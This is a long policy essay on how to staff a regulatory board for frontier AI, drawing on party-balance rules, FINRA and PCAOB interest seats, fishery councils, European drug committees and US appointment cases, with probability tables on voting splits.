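Party may also affect how the SEC punishes companies. Career staff investigate a firm and recommend a penalty, and the commissioners then vote on it. *Partisan Regulatory Actions*, a study of the commission's investigations and enforcement, found heavier fines for firms whose politics were out of line with the regulator's, especially when the commissioners were more partisan, according to a summary from Simon Business School. This does not prove bias, because firms of different political leanings may also differ in other ways that affect their fines. But it should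 worry anyone designing a board for frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI's Greg Brockman have given money to opposing political networks, so board members would know roughly where each company stood.

### Five seats and an issue that splits both parties

Suppose that half the potential members from each party favour strict oversight of frontier AI and half favour a light touch. A board has three members from one party and two from the other, all drawn at random. Each member is equally likely to hold either view, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations of views. Two of these are unanimous, one in each direction, so the probability of a unanimous board is 2/32, or 1 in 16. Another ten have a single dissenter, who could be any of the five members and hold either view. The probability of a 4–1 or 5–0 split is therefore 12/32, or 3 in 8.

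If the parties have the same mix of views on AI, a member's party doesn't help predict how he or she will vote on it, so a party limit cannot balance the board. Five members drawn at random from one party would have the same odds of any given split on AI as five chosen under the limit. The limit starts to affect the board's balance when the parties' views on AI diverge.

| Share favouring strict oversight (majority party / minority party) | 3–2 party board: unanimous | 3–2 party board: at least 4–1 | One-party board: unanimous | One-party board: at least 4–1 |
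|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 6% | 38% | 6% | 38% |
| 70% / 30% | 4% | 33% | 17% | 56% |
| 90% / 10% | 1% | 16% | 59% | 92% |

The limit in the last row strongly protects against a one-sided board, but it also makes close splits on AI very likely, most of them along party lines.

A president who cared mainly about AI could obey the party limit and still appoint five members who agreed with him on it, three from his own party and two from the other. A Republican who wanted strict oversight could look for three people who think like Josh Hawley and two who think like Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who co-sponsored Hawley's bill. Nixon used this method, and it would be much easier for AI than it now is for most subjects. Feinstein and Hemel describe a shortage of candidates from the other party who share the president's views, which arises because party and ideology have become so closely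 linked. If half of the other party agreed with the president on AI, there would be no shortage.

To obstruct the president, the opposition's Senate leader could insist on his or her own candidates. If the leader chose them for party loyalty, without regard to their views on AI, the president would still control three votes. Both minority members would happen to agree with the president a quarter of the time, only one would agree half of the time, and neither would agree the remaining quarter. A leader who cared about AI could choose two people who disagreed with the president about it every time, but both Senate parties were divided on the subject in 2026, so it is unclear what a leader would look for.

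A party label is a crude measure of a member's views, but there is a public record of it. Congress would find it harder to limit views directly, for example by allowing no more than three members who favour compulsory testing, because people do not register their opinions on testing and a candidate could change position the week before a nomination.

### Does party balance help or harm a technical board?

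Supporters of the rule expect minority members to warn others about what the majority is doing. Congress and the courts cannot check everything an agency does, but they can react when a commissioner publishes a dissent or tells allies in Congress what the majority is planning. The SEC offers some support for this. *What will happen when the SEC minority becomes the majority*, by the law firm BCLP, recounts that the Republican commissioner Hester Peirce called a 2023 rule on private funds "unlawful" in her dissent that year. A court later struck the rule down. Dissents also show companies how policy may change. *Predicting What's Next For SEC By Looking At Past Dissents* (Nawaz, Zimmerman and Ulmer, 2025) uses the Republican minority's votes to forecast which policies the incoming Republican majority would change.

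These are examples, and nobody has yet shown that party limits generally make agencies easier to supervise. Feinstein and Hemel point out that the majority can withhold information from minority members, and that Congress may ignore the minority's warnings. Members may also write some dissents to build a reputation for party loyalty. Devins and Lewis cite research finding that FCC commissioners file more separate statements after a change of administration for this reason. Members of a frontier AI board would also see trade secrets and possibly classified test results. If a member passed these to allies in Congress, outsiders might struggle to tell whether the member was exposing a cover-up or leaking a company's methods.

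The second argument for the rule is that it moderates decisions. In experiments, people who already agree become more extreme after talking to one another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses this finding to suggest that an agency with members of only one party might adopt a more extreme position than any of them started with. The best evidence from real institutions concerns judges. Sunstein and Thomas Miles found that federal appeal judges voted far more politically when presidents of the same party had chosen all three judges on a panel than when the panel was mixed. The effect may be weaker in a commission, since its members already hear opposing arguments from lobbyists and lawyers. Gensler has said that Republican commissioners' views could influence SEC rules even when those commissioners voted against the rules. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the many 3–2 votes suggest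 that any concessions were seldom enough to win a Republican vote.

Critics say that dividing seats by party brings party conflict into technical questions. The FCC's votes show that expertise alone does not decide its cases, and the SEC's 3–2 votes suggest the same. But the SEC's party limit stayed the same while its votes became more partisan, so the limit alone cannot have caused the change. As the parties moved apart, the same rule began to put people with sharply opposed views on the commission.

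The NRC is the most useful comparison for frontier AI because it deals with the safety of a dangerous technology under the same limit of three members from one party. In Ho's data, as Feinstein and Hemel report them, the number of dissents and separate concurrences per commissioner was 172 at the FCC, 6 at the SEC and 3 at the NRC. The agencies have different caseloads, and the figures predate the SEC's recent quarrels, but a gap that large suggests that party seats don't inevitably produce party fights. The level of conflict probably depends mostly on the subject, with the rule bringing in whatever disagreement the parties already have about it. If AI becomes a party issue, a board with party seats will probably behave more like the recent SEC than the NRC in Ho's data. An odd number of members would at least let it reach decisions, whereas the six-member Federal Election Commission can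 deadlock three to three along party lines.

I would be wrong to count the alternative as free of politics, however.

Without a party limit, all five members of the board could come from the president's party. They might disagree less, but only because the other party would have no seats.

Krotoszynski, Hodge and Wintermyer (2015), in *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism*, argue that the Constitution lets Congress impose party limits or protect commissioners from dismissal, but not both, because the combination forces presidents to rely on political enemies they cannot remove. *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that protection, so the objection now has little force. The ruling also weakened the case for party limits, because a minority member who can be dismissed at any time is less free to raise the alarm. After the ruling, reports suggested that Trump would dismiss the FCC's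 only remaining Democrat, Anna Gomez. Levin (2026), in *The Particular Dangers of Slaughter's Impact on the FCC*, doubted it, because her departure would leave the commission without the three members it needs for a quorum, and its Republican chairman still had rules he wanted to change.

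## Seats reserved for industry, the public and experts

A law can also divide a board's seats by occupation or stake, without regard to party. Each of these interest seats is reserved for a named group, such as industry, consumers or independent experts. Plans for frontier AI already include them. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis's proposed body, modelled on FINRA, would have independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. A bill from Senator Mark Warner also provides for stakeholder seats.

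For each reserved seat, the law has to define the group, and somebody has to decide whether a candidate belongs to it. A narrow definition, such as holding a professional licence, is easy to check but excludes people who have the same interests and no licence. A broad definition, such as knowledge of the subject, leaves most of the choice to whoever makes the appointment. The law should also specify whether the member is there to represent the group or only to understand it. For example, a fishing industry representative who votes for smaller catches may have let down the people who nominated him, whereas a fisheries scientist may cast the same vote because the data support it.

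Four existing boards handle these choices differently.

| Board | Seats | Who decides that a person fits | Does the holder represent the group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | 10 industry, 11 public, 1 chief executive | Member firms elect seven industry governors; the board appoints the other industry governors and all the public ones | The elected industry governors come closest |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Exactly 2 accountants among 5 members | The SEC | No |
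| Regional fishery management councils | Appointed seats shared between commercial and recreational fishing, alongside officials | State governors nominate and the Secretary of Commerce chooses | Partly |
| European committee for human medicines | 1 for each member state, plus up to 5 co-opted experts | Each state for its own seat | No |

### Industry and public governors at FINRA

FINRA divides seven of its ten industry seats among brokerage firms by size, measured by number of registered persons (staff registered to work in the securities business). Firms with up to 150 elect three governors, firms with 151 to 499 elect one, and firms with 500 or more elect three. The other three seats go to a floor member of the New York Stock Exchange, someone from an independent financial planning firm or an insurance company affiliate, and someone from an affiliate of an investment company (Federal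 Register, 2008). Large firms therefore cannot take the small firms' seats, whatever their market share.

The public seats have a much looser definition. A public governor must have no "material business relationship" with a broker, a dealer or a self-regulatory organisation, but the by-laws do not define "material". The board decides how many public governors to have and appoints them from candidates its own nominating committee chooses. The main constraint on the board is that FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry ones.

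That margin has shrunk. FINRA once had 13 public governors on a board of 24, then 12 on a board of 23, and in 2026 it has 11 on a board of 22. With ten industry seats, the by-laws require at least 11 public governors. Public governors still outnumber industry governors, but they are no longer a majority of the whole board, because the chief executive holds the remaining seat. If a decision needs votes from more than half of all governors, the ten industry governors can now block it with one other governor's support, whereas they needed two on the 24-member board.

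The public seats exist because of past scandals. According to Stoltmann and Edwards in *FINRA Governance Review*, the New York Stock Exchange added three public members to its thirty-person board during the Great Depression. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), agreed to a non-industry majority after academics found that its members had colluded to widen trading spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices. NASD had long known about the collusion and had done nothing to protect the public.

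### Composition drift

The people in public seats can come to share the industry's outlook even if the number of those seats never changes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this "composition drift" and names it as a risk for an AI body modelled on FINRA. It can happen when a board recruits public members from the industry or relabels an industry member as a public one, or when a public member acquires industry ties after taking the seat.

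Stoltmann and Edwards found examples of all three when they reviewed FINRA's board in 2017 for an association of lawyers who represent investors. Eileen Murray was a public governor while she was co-chief executive of the hedge fund Bridgewater. William Heyman, of the insurer Travelers, joined the board of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, as an industry governor. The NASD reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as "public" in 2006, although he still worked for Travelers. By 2017 he was FINRA's chairman and had served for about fourteen years, despite a limit of two consecutive three-year terms. Carol Anthony Davidson became a public governor in 2013 and a year later joined the board of Legg Mason, an asset manager that owned a FINRA member firm.

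FINRA used a stricter definition of "public" for arbitrators, who help settle disputes between brokers and their customers. It barred people who worked for hedge funds, mutual funds or investment advisers from serving as public arbitrators. Murray would therefore not have qualified as one, despite being eligible to help govern FINRA as a member of the public.

The review raised concerns about five of the 13 public governors and one who had recently left. If those five had always voted with the ten industry governors, the industry would have had 15 votes out of 24. The review shows who held the public seats, but Stoltmann and Edwards did not examine votes, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what those governors did. Their association also had an interest in a tougher FINRA, and a governor who spent a career on Wall Street may be better at spotting misconduct there.

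A 2012 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows why so little is known. It found that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance. The SEC told the auditors that it periodically checked whether the board had the required mix of members, including public governors. But it had not examined conflicts of interest, or whether governors stepped aside from decisions that affected them.

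Some evidence suggests that FINRA's decisions are lenient, though it is hard to trace this to the board's seats. Kahn describes an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. The industry's money, the staff's caution or the wording of the rule could explain this just as well as the public governors could.

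Drift can also reinforce itself. FINRA's by-laws require at least as many public governors as industry governors on the nominating committee. If the numbers are equal, one public governor who sides with the industry gives it a majority, and the committee can then nominate more candidates like that one. When FINRA was founded in 2007, the Massachusetts Securities Division proposed letting investors and their representatives, including groups such as the Consumer Federation of America, choose the public governors, but FINRA's board kept that power.

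Of FINRA's eleven public governors in 2026, three are former senior securities regulators, one is the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund, and two had senior jobs at the brokerage firms Morgan Stanley and Piper Sandler. FINRA's short descriptions of the eleven don't mention links to any investor-advocacy group.

### Two accountants, and no more

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Like FINRA, it is a private non-profit body under the SEC, but the SEC appoints all its members and the audit firms elect none. Under *15 USC 7211*, exactly two of the five members must be or have been certified public accountants. All members work full-time and may receive no money from an audit firm except a fixed pension. An accountant who chairs the board must have stopped practising at least five years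 before appointment.

The board must have exactly two accountants, so it always has somebody who knows how an audit works, and accountants can never form a majority. The category is also unusually easy to check, since a person either has held the licence or has not. This rules out the kind of reclassification the NASD used to make Heyman a public governor.

But a licence reveals little about a person's sympathies. George Botic, an accountant appointed in 2023, had worked for the PCAOB since its creation and had led its inspections of audit firms, according to Accounting Today's *SEC appoints George Botic to succeed Duane DesParte at PCAOB*. Christina Ho, another accountant on the board, had started her career at the audit firm Deloitte and voted against several proposed standards, including one on what auditors should do about a client's breaches of the law. The board later dropped that proposal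 amid widespread opposition from audit firms, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB board member Christina Ho resigns*. The limit on accountants had kept the profession to two votes on the board, but it could not protect the proposal from outside pressure.

The rule also reserves no seat for investors, the people the board is meant to protect. The law requires all five members to have shown a commitment to investors and the public, which is much harder to verify than a licence. In 2020 one member, Brown, complained that the board had changed its agenda without adequately consulting investors and had dropped matters they had asked it to include. NYSSCPA reported that he was the only dissenter. With all five seats filled, at least two of the three non-accountants must have voted against him, so the limit on accountants had not given investors a majority.

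These votes are only anecdotes. A reversal in 2025 is better evidence that the seat rule matters less than who supervises the board. In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted two rules on what audit firms must report about themselves and their work. It withdrew them in February 2025, after the change of administration, according to Thomson Reuters' *Member Ho Gives PCAOB a Bad Grade*. The rules needed approval from the SEC, which was by then under new leadership. The SEC did not force out the board's chair until July, so the board withdrew the rules before its membership was overhauled.

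The SEC then sought candidates for all five seats (Atkins, 2025, *Statement on Commencement of Appointment Process*). In January 2026 it chose a chairman who had retired from Ernst & Young in 2019 after 40 years, early enough to satisfy the five-year rule. By August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). The number of accountants set by law stayed at two throughout this period.

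### Fishing councils

Eight regional councils manage fishing in American federal waters, mostly between 3 and 200 nautical miles from the shore. They write plans for each fishery and set annual catch limits, subject to the Secretary of Commerce's approval. Their voting members are state and federal fisheries officials and people the secretary appoints from lists that state governors submit. Appointees serve for up to three years at a time.

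Under the law, appointed members must qualify as experts and may also be chosen because they fish. They must be knowledgeable about managing or harvesting fish through their work, "scientific expertise, or training", according to the text on OpenJurist, and the secretary writes the criteria for judging this. The secretary must also try to divide the seats fairly between people active in commercial and recreational fishing.

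Some regions have extra categories. On the Pacific council, one seat rotates among Indian tribes with federally recognised fishing rights. On the Gulf council, every governor's list must include at least one nominee each from commercial, recreational and charter fishing, and one other person who knows about conservation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026). The Gulf rule applies to the governors' lists, from which the secretary still chooses.

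These categories can be awkward to apply to charter fishing, because the captain runs a business but the passengers are recreational fishermen. A council's apparent balance therefore depends on whether charter captains are counted as commercial or recreational, even though the votes are the same either way.

Okey (2003) reported in *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States* that commercial fishing interests held 49% of the appointed seats between 1990 and 2001, recreational interests 33% and everyone else 17%. He thought the dominance of fishing interests might be the most fundamental reason that fisheries management had failed. The figures do not show that the secretary broke the law, which calls for balance between commercial and recreational fishing but guarantees no seats for conservationists.

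In an undergraduate thesis, *Capture of the United States Regional Fishery Management Councils*, Dovell (2018) used a change in the law to test whether the share of seats held by each group affected catch limits. Before 2010 councils could ignore their scientific committees' advice on how much fish to catch, but from 2010 their limits could not exceed the scientists' figure. Dovell expected the fishing groups to influence the limits before the change and to lose that influence afterwards. Instead, she found no significant effect before 2010 and a meaningful effect of recreational members after it.

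One student thesis cannot settle the question. If fishing interests dominated nearly every council before 2010, there may have been too little variation between councils for a statistical test to detect their influence. The scientists' figure is also only an upper limit, so members can still argue about how far below it to go. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer capture from a list of members. In *The Second Commons*, Welch (2013) accepts that the industry dominates the councils but questions whether this explains their failures.

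The members' incentives may matter as much as their number. Costello and Grainger (2015), in *Property rights, regulatory capture, and exploitation of natural resources*, studied fisheries that introduced catch shares, which give individual firms a secure right to part of the catch. Regulators managed fish stocks more conservatively where firms held strong rights, especially stocks with a history of overfishing. A firm with a secure share profits when the stock recovers, so it has less reason to press for a big catch this year. By the same logic, a board member from an AI company would probably vote differently if the company were liable for harm its models caused.

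People who fish in the Gulf disagree about which group dominates their fishery management council. Sport Fishing's *Time to End Commercial-Fishing Bias in Fishery Management Councils* complained of a bias towards commercial fishing, while National Fisherman's *Can Gulf fishermen help balance the fishery management council* argued that private recreational fishing had taken over. Both were opinion pieces with an obvious side. Reserving seats for user groups gave each group a lasting reason to track how many seats the others held.

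### National seats and co-opted experts in Europe

Drug companies have no seats on the European Medicines Agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP), which assesses new drugs for the European Union. Under *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), each member state appoints one member and one alternate for a renewable three-year term, after consulting the agency's management board. Iceland and Norway also have members. The committee can co-opt up to five more members when it needs expertise in a particular scientific field, choosing from experts whom the states or the agency have nominated, according to the agency's *CHMP members*.

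Members who hold national seats at the European Medicines Agency are not meant to act as national delegates, so states must not give them instructions that conflict with the members' tasks or the agency's. EUPATI's *Assessment, opinion and EC decision* explains that a team of assessors in the national drugs agency supports each member's work. A lone expert judging a frontier model, with no staff and a few days to read the file, would depend far more on what the developer chose to point out.

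It is less clear how much national seats affect decisions. The ban on conflicting instructions applies to governments and is weak evidence of how members vote. A good test would compare members' votes on drugs made by companies from their own country with their votes on other drugs. No such study appears to exist, so the committee is better evidence that the arrangement can work than that it removes national bias.

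The design has one clear advantage for a fast-changing industry, which is that the seats belong to states, so a merger, a new business model or a quarrel between drug companies does not affect who is entitled to one. The committee can use its five co-opted places to respond to new science without changing the rest of its membership. Letting the committee choose these five people is fairly safe because they cannot outvote the national members.

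### When a category splits

Suppose Congress sets up a nine-member board for frontier AI, with three seats each for developers, independent experts and the public. When the law passes, the developers want much the same things. Two years later they have split into an open camp, which publishes its models' weights, and a closed camp, which keeps them secret and sells access. When the board has to vote on restricting the release of weights, the closed camp supports the restriction and the open camp opposes it. The law requires three developers on the board but doesn't specify how to divide their seats between the two camps.

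Suppose also that each of the six other members is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. The restriction needs five votes to pass, so if the closed camp has *c* of the developer seats, it needs at least 5 − *c* votes from the other six members.

| Developer seats, closed / open | Other votes needed | Chance that the restriction passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 2 of 6 | 89% |
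| 2 / 1 | 3 of 6 | 66% |
| 1 / 2 | 4 of 6 | 34% |
| 0 / 3 | 5 of 6 | 11% |

Every row is lawful, yet the chance of a restriction ranges from one in nine to nearly nine in ten. Whoever decides which camp gets the developer seats has a large influence on the result, even though developers hold only a third of the board's seats.

If the companies elect their own members, the outcome depends on the voting rule. Suppose there are 30 developers, of which 24 are open and small and six are closed and earn 80% of the revenue. If each seat is filled by a separate majority vote, the open camp wins all three seats when each company has one vote, and the closed camp wins all three when votes are proportional to revenue. FINRA's method of reserving seats for firms of different sizes would give each camp at least one seat, but only because the camps in this example happen to differ in size. It would not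 ensure that both sides were represented if large companies disagreed with one another, as Meta and Anthropic did over open weights in July 2026.

If the president appoints the developers, he can pick any row in the table. If the board fills its own vacancies, as FINRA's does for most of its seats, members who took office before the split will choose the new members and may well prefer people like themselves. An official who can rewrite the definition of "developer" also has power, because a definition that covers only companies with very large computing budgets could exclude most of the open camp without mentioning open weights.

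The other six seats can age as well. An independent expert may start advising one of the camps, and a consumer group that cared mainly about privacy when the law passed may have nothing useful to say about model weights. (Members' financial ties raise separate problems, which a change of category would not cure.)

### Competence criteria, co-opted seats and scheduled reviews

Congress could avoid naming developers and ask for three members with experience of building or testing advanced AI systems. This criterion would work despite the split, because people in both camps would meet it. It would also leave the choice to the appointer, who could still pick any row in the table and could defend that choice more easily. The fishing councils use a broad test of knowledge, and 82% of their appointed members in Okey's data still came from the two fishing groups. The law also required the secretary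 to balance those groups, so the test was not solely responsible. But when most of the people who know a subject work in the industry, a test of knowledge or experience will tend to select them.

Congress could build on the PCAOB's rule by capping the number of members from industry. For example, it could allow no more than three who had worked for a frontier developer in the past five years. A cap would cope better than reserved seats with changes in the industry. However many camps the developers split into, the cap would still limit their combined number, and no camp could claim a legal right to a seat. The drawback is that a camp may have nobody on the board who understands its technology.

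Co-opted seats could fill that gap quickly. Suppose the closed camp holds all three developer seats and the board adds two members from the open camp. The board now has eleven members and a restriction needs six votes, so the closed camp must win over three of the six other members instead of two. Its chance of success falls from 89% to 66%, the same as if the camps had split the original three seats two to one. But if the closed camp's allies control the new appointments and add two of their own instead, its chance rises to 98%.

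The procedure for co-opting members matters more than the number of extra seats. In Europe, member states or the agency nominate co-opted members to supply missing expertise. An AI board could require seven of its nine members to approve each co-option, so that the three developers and three allies could not add a member by themselves. But any three members could then block a co-option, including the three developers.

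A scheduled review addresses the problem more directly, by checking at fixed intervals whether the categories still fit the industry. The fishing councils have a version of this. Since 1991, *16 USC 1852* has required the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress every year on the membership of each council. The report must describe each fishery and the number of people taking part, assess whether they have a fair share of the seats, and set out plans to correct any imbalance. Critics can use these figures to argue for change, but the secretary does not have to change the categories. Nearly all of the period Okey studied came after the reports began.

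Reviews are also slow to change the board's membership if sitting members keep their seats. Suppose reviews take place every two years and one developer seat opens each year. If the industry splits just after a review, the next review is two years away, and it could take up to another year for a seat to open. The first seat could change hands as late as three years after the split, and the last as late as five. Congress could let the review end members' terms early, but a president who controlled the review could then use it to remove opponents.

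Competence criteria with a limit on developers' seats look like the safest basis for the main seats, since they need the least maintenance. A few co-opted seats would cope better with a sudden split, provided that neither camp controlled the nominations. The review is most useful as a check on both methods, and it needs a default outcome in case the reviewers cannot agree. If the default keeps the old categories, the camp that already has the seats gains from delay. If it opens the reserved seats to anyone with the required competence, that camp has a reason to settle, but the official who makes the appointments may prefer that the reviewers fail to agree.

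## Who holds the power to appoint

Whoever appoints a board's members can get around many of the rules about who may serve. A president can obey a limit on how many members come from one party and still pick five people who agree with him about AI, and FINRA's board has put people from finance in seats meant for the public. The table lists five alternatives to the usual American method, in which the president nominates members and the Senate confirms them.

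| Who appoints | Case | Who could take control | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | US vaccine advisory committee | The health secretary | Two days |
| Several officials, each with fixed seats | French nuclear safety authority | The president, who fills three of the five seats | Up to six years |
| An official who must choose from a list | Missouri's appeal courts | Lawyers, who hold four of the seven places on the body that writes the list | No time, since they already have a majority |
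| A foundation, with a veto for regulators | International accounting standard-setter | The foundation's trustees | About five years |
| The board itself | OpenAI's nonprofit board | A majority of directors, or people the company cannot afford to lose | Five days |

### One official

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on how Americans should use vaccines. Its members vote on each recommendation, and the CDC's director decides whether to adopt it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026). Once the director adopts a recommendation, insurers are legally required to cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient.

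The US health secretary picks the members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17, saying he wanted to restore public trust in vaccines, and two days later he named the first replacements. Selection had previously taken about two years. The department used to invite applications widely, ask for references and conflict-of-interest forms, and have a steering committee review the candidates, according to federal judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

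*Reconstituted CDC ACIP Holds First Meeting*, from the immunologists' society AAI (2025), reports that ACIP's seven new members first met on 25 June. The panel voted then to have manufacturers stop using the preservative thimerosal in flu vaccines. In September it stopped recommending COVID vaccines as routine and left the choice to patients and their doctors. It also opposed giving children under four a combined measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox vaccine, as Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*. In December it voted 8–3 that parents should decide whether to vaccinate a newborn against hepatitis B if the mother tests negative. The CDC wrote the thimerosal, COVID and hepatitis B changes into its schedules.

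On 5 January 2026 the department cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without asking the panel it had chosen.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a panel to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and for the work it has to do. On 16 March 2026 Murphy held that the new panel probably broke this rule. He found that at most six of its fifteen members had any meaningful experience of vaccines. He suspended thirteen appointments, every vote the new panel had taken and the January cuts. He did not reinstate the old members, and he left the government free to assemble a lawful panel.

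Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the government appealed only the suspension of the members. The government could win without a ruling on the panel's balance. *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026) raises the possibility that the medical groups had no standing to sue, or that appointments are not the kind of final decision a court can review. At the hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees.

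Meanwhile the panel has produced nothing. It did not meet between the ruling and the hearing, and cancelled two meetings. The government says the panel lacks a quorum to recommend flu shots. On 10 November IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) still described the situation as unsettled. Doctors do have a childhood schedule to follow, because the ruling restored the one from May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. Trump has tried to get round that too. In August he signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

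Kennedy therefore gained control in two days, but the court took nine months to stop him. Its remedy replaced the panel he had chosen, but the resulting panel could not meet. Nobody has shown that an industry was behind his actions, so this was not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. But a company that won over the appointing official could gain control of a board in the same way.

The legal defence is also weaker than it looks, because Murphy judged the members' expertise partly by the panel's charter and membership plan, and the government writes both. In December 2025 the government dropped the general requirement for agencies to have such plans. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New ACIP Charter Signals Possible Change in Priorities for Committee* (2026) reports that the government changed the charter's wording in a renewal that took effect on 1 April, and CIDRAP's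 *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports another new charter in May. An appointer can also leave a panel idle. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reports that a separate body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, last met in 2024.

### Several officials with fixed shares

France set up an independent nuclear safety authority in 2006 under five commissioners. The president of the Republic names three of them, including the chair, and the presidents of the National Assembly and the Senate name one each. In January 2025 the authority absorbed the state's institute for nuclear safety research, but it kept the five commissioners.

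Each commissioner serves a single six-year term, so nobody can offer a second term in return for a favourable vote, though a government could still offer some other job afterwards. The president may dismiss a commissioner only for a serious breach of duty. The president also picks the chair, but committees of the two chambers can reject the choice if three-fifths of the votes cast are against it.

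The division of appointments protects the board less than it seems to, because the president fills three of the five seats, which is a majority. The length of members' terms slows him down. To control the board through his own appointees, he must fill all three of his seats, and if every member serves a full term, the last can take up to six years to open, while his own term is five years. He can get three votes sooner if the head of the National Assembly is an ally, as is common.

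A split of two, two and one would be safer, because no appointer could appoint a majority alone. It would also make stalemate more likely if the three appointers wanted different things.

There is some evidence that the French authority can act against the state's interests. In October 2016 it ordered urgent checks that required EDF, the mostly state-owned operator, to shut down five reactors early. One decision is not enough to show that the appointment rules were responsible, and France also had a strong corps of nuclear engineers who might have insisted on the checks under any rules.

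A government with a majority in parliament can change the authority more quickly by rewriting the law. The National Assembly rejected the merger with the research institute in March 2023, but the government got it passed a year later. The merger did not affect the commissioners' seats, but another law could.

### Why the United States cannot copy France

In 1974 Congress gave the new Federal Election Commission six voting members. The president, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate each chose two, and both chambers had to confirm all six.

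The Supreme Court struck this down in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. Anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer of the United States.
2. The Constitution's Appointments Clause lays down how officers get their posts. The president nominates them and the Senate consents. For inferior officers, who have a superior below the president, Congress may instead give the choice to the president alone, to a court or to the head of a department.
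3. The election commissioners made rules, decided cases and took people to court, so they were officers.
4. The Speaker and the president pro tempore are not on the list of people who may appoint officers. The president's own two choices failed as well, because the clause gives the House no part in confirming them.

Congress responded within months by letting the president nominate all six, with the Senate's consent.

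If an American board could block the release of an AI model, its members would almost certainly be officers. Congress therefore could not let the Speaker fill one seat and the Senate leader another, as the heads of the parliamentary chambers do in France. It could make the members inferior officers and divide the appointments among, say, the secretaries of commerce, energy and defence. But all three secretaries work for the president, so they would lack the independence of the French chambers' heads.

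An advisory body can avoid this limit. *Buckley* allowed people chosen by Congress to investigate and gather information. Congressional leaders picked nine of the ten members of the commission that investigated the 9/11 attacks, and the president picked the chair. On the same basis, leaders of both parties could pick members of a panel that tested AI models and published its findings.

The AI panel would have to remain truly advisory, however. *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) concerned the Preventive Services Task Force, another expert health panel, whose recommendations decide what insurers must cover. The Supreme Court treated its members as officers and upheld their appointment because the health secretary, who heads a department, had chosen them and could supervise and dismiss them. If Congress made a model's release depend on the AI panel's vote, calling the panel "advisory"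 would probably not stop courts from treating its members as officers too.

Private bodies can also avoid the Appointments Clause, since their directors are not officers of the United States. This is why FINRA's member firms can elect governors. But Congress cannot make a government board private by changing its label. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose members the SEC appoints, is nominally private, yet the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government in a 2010 ruling on how the SEC could dismiss those members. Private bodies also face limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

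The Appointments Clause covers only federal officers, so states have more freedom to experiment with how they appoint members of their own boards.

### A choice from a list

Since 1940, Missouri has divided the power to appoint its appeal judges between a commission and the governor. Voters wanted to loosen the party bosses' hold on the courts. For each vacancy, the commission sends the governor three names, and the governor must pick one. The state's lawyers elect three of the seven commissioners, the governor appoints three people who are not lawyers, and the seventh is a judge of the state supreme court.

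Since the judge is also a lawyer, lawyers always hold four of the seven votes. The governor's appointees serve staggered six-year terms, so a new governor needs between four and six years to choose all three, and even then must win over one of the four lawyers to get a majority. If the governor refuses every name for 60 days, the commission makes the appointment, so the governor has little reason to hold out. In 2007 Governor Matt Blunt, a Republican, complained about the names he had received but appointed one of them.

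How much a list limits the appointer depends on how the commission chooses the names. Suppose 30% of the qualified candidates share the governor's views. If the commission picks three at random, the chance that at least one shares those views is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The commission can reduce that chance to zero by listing only candidates who don't share them. It can also effectively make the choice itself by listing one serious candidate and two whom the governor could never accept.

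Critics say that Missouri's lawyers have used this power. The legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick found in *The Politics of Merit Selection* (2009) that nominees who had given money to politicians had mostly given it to Democrats. This may only reflect the politics of the lawyers who apply. Still, in 2012 voters rejected, by about three to one, a plan that would have let the governor appoint a majority of the commission.

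North Carolina let dentists elect six of the eight members of the board that regulates them. After dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth more cheaply, the board sent at least 47 letters telling such businesses to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board could not claim a state's usual immunity from competition law, because active members of the profession controlled it and the state did not supervise its actions. This is fairly clear evidence that a profession may use a board against its competitors when it holds most of the seats and has a financial interest.

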